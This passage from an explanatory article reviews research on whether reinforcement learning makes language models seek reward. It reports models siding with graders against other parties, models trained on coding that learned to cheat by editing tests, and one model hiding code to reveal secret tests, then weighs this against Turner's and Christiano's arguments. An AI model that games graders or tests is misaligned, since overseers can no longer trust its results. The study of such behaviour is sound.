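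During training, the models also sided with the grader on style more often across 14 sets of coding tasks. The increase was clear on some tasks but weak or uncertain on others. The models' choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later versions simply absorb any document more readily.

The researchers also tested two models that the safety organisation Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks, and that had learned to cheat by editing the tests. The figures below are for a choice between two ways of writing lists in code, averaged over conflicts between the grader and three other parties:

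| Model | Gap in the grader's favour, original model | Gap after learning to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned cheating by editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that one trick. Editing test files wouldn't be enough to show this, because a model can learn to do it without any general tendency to please graders.

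Højmark and colleagues also review evidence from other models:

- METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. It had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had run in the same setup.
- Anthropic found internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
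- For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader during training tasks. The model's behaviour changed and its reward fell.

The Fable result directly supports one step in Christiano's argument because it shows that representing the grader helped the model earn reward.

The evidence that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking is still limited. The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. A simpler measure, how often o3 took actions aimed at the grader in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, rose little, if at all. The rate was between 39% and 42% in the early and late versions.

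These results count against applying Turner's prediction to language models, but they don't refute the essay. A model that follows the grader against its developers' wishes is not necessarily a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because it may pursue the grader's approval for some further purpose, or only in situations that resemble its training. The essay also states that it had not analysed models that first learn from large amounts of text, which have already learned about graders and rewards when reinforcement learning begins. By Turner's account, reward can strengthen thoughts about reward if the model already has them.

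Moving the coin helped in CoinRun because the reward moved with it, so an agent that kept running to the wall got less reward. The same remedy may not work when the reward is a grader's approval, because the two cannot be separated in training. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that correctly predicts the grader will score well on any new training examples, however varied they are.
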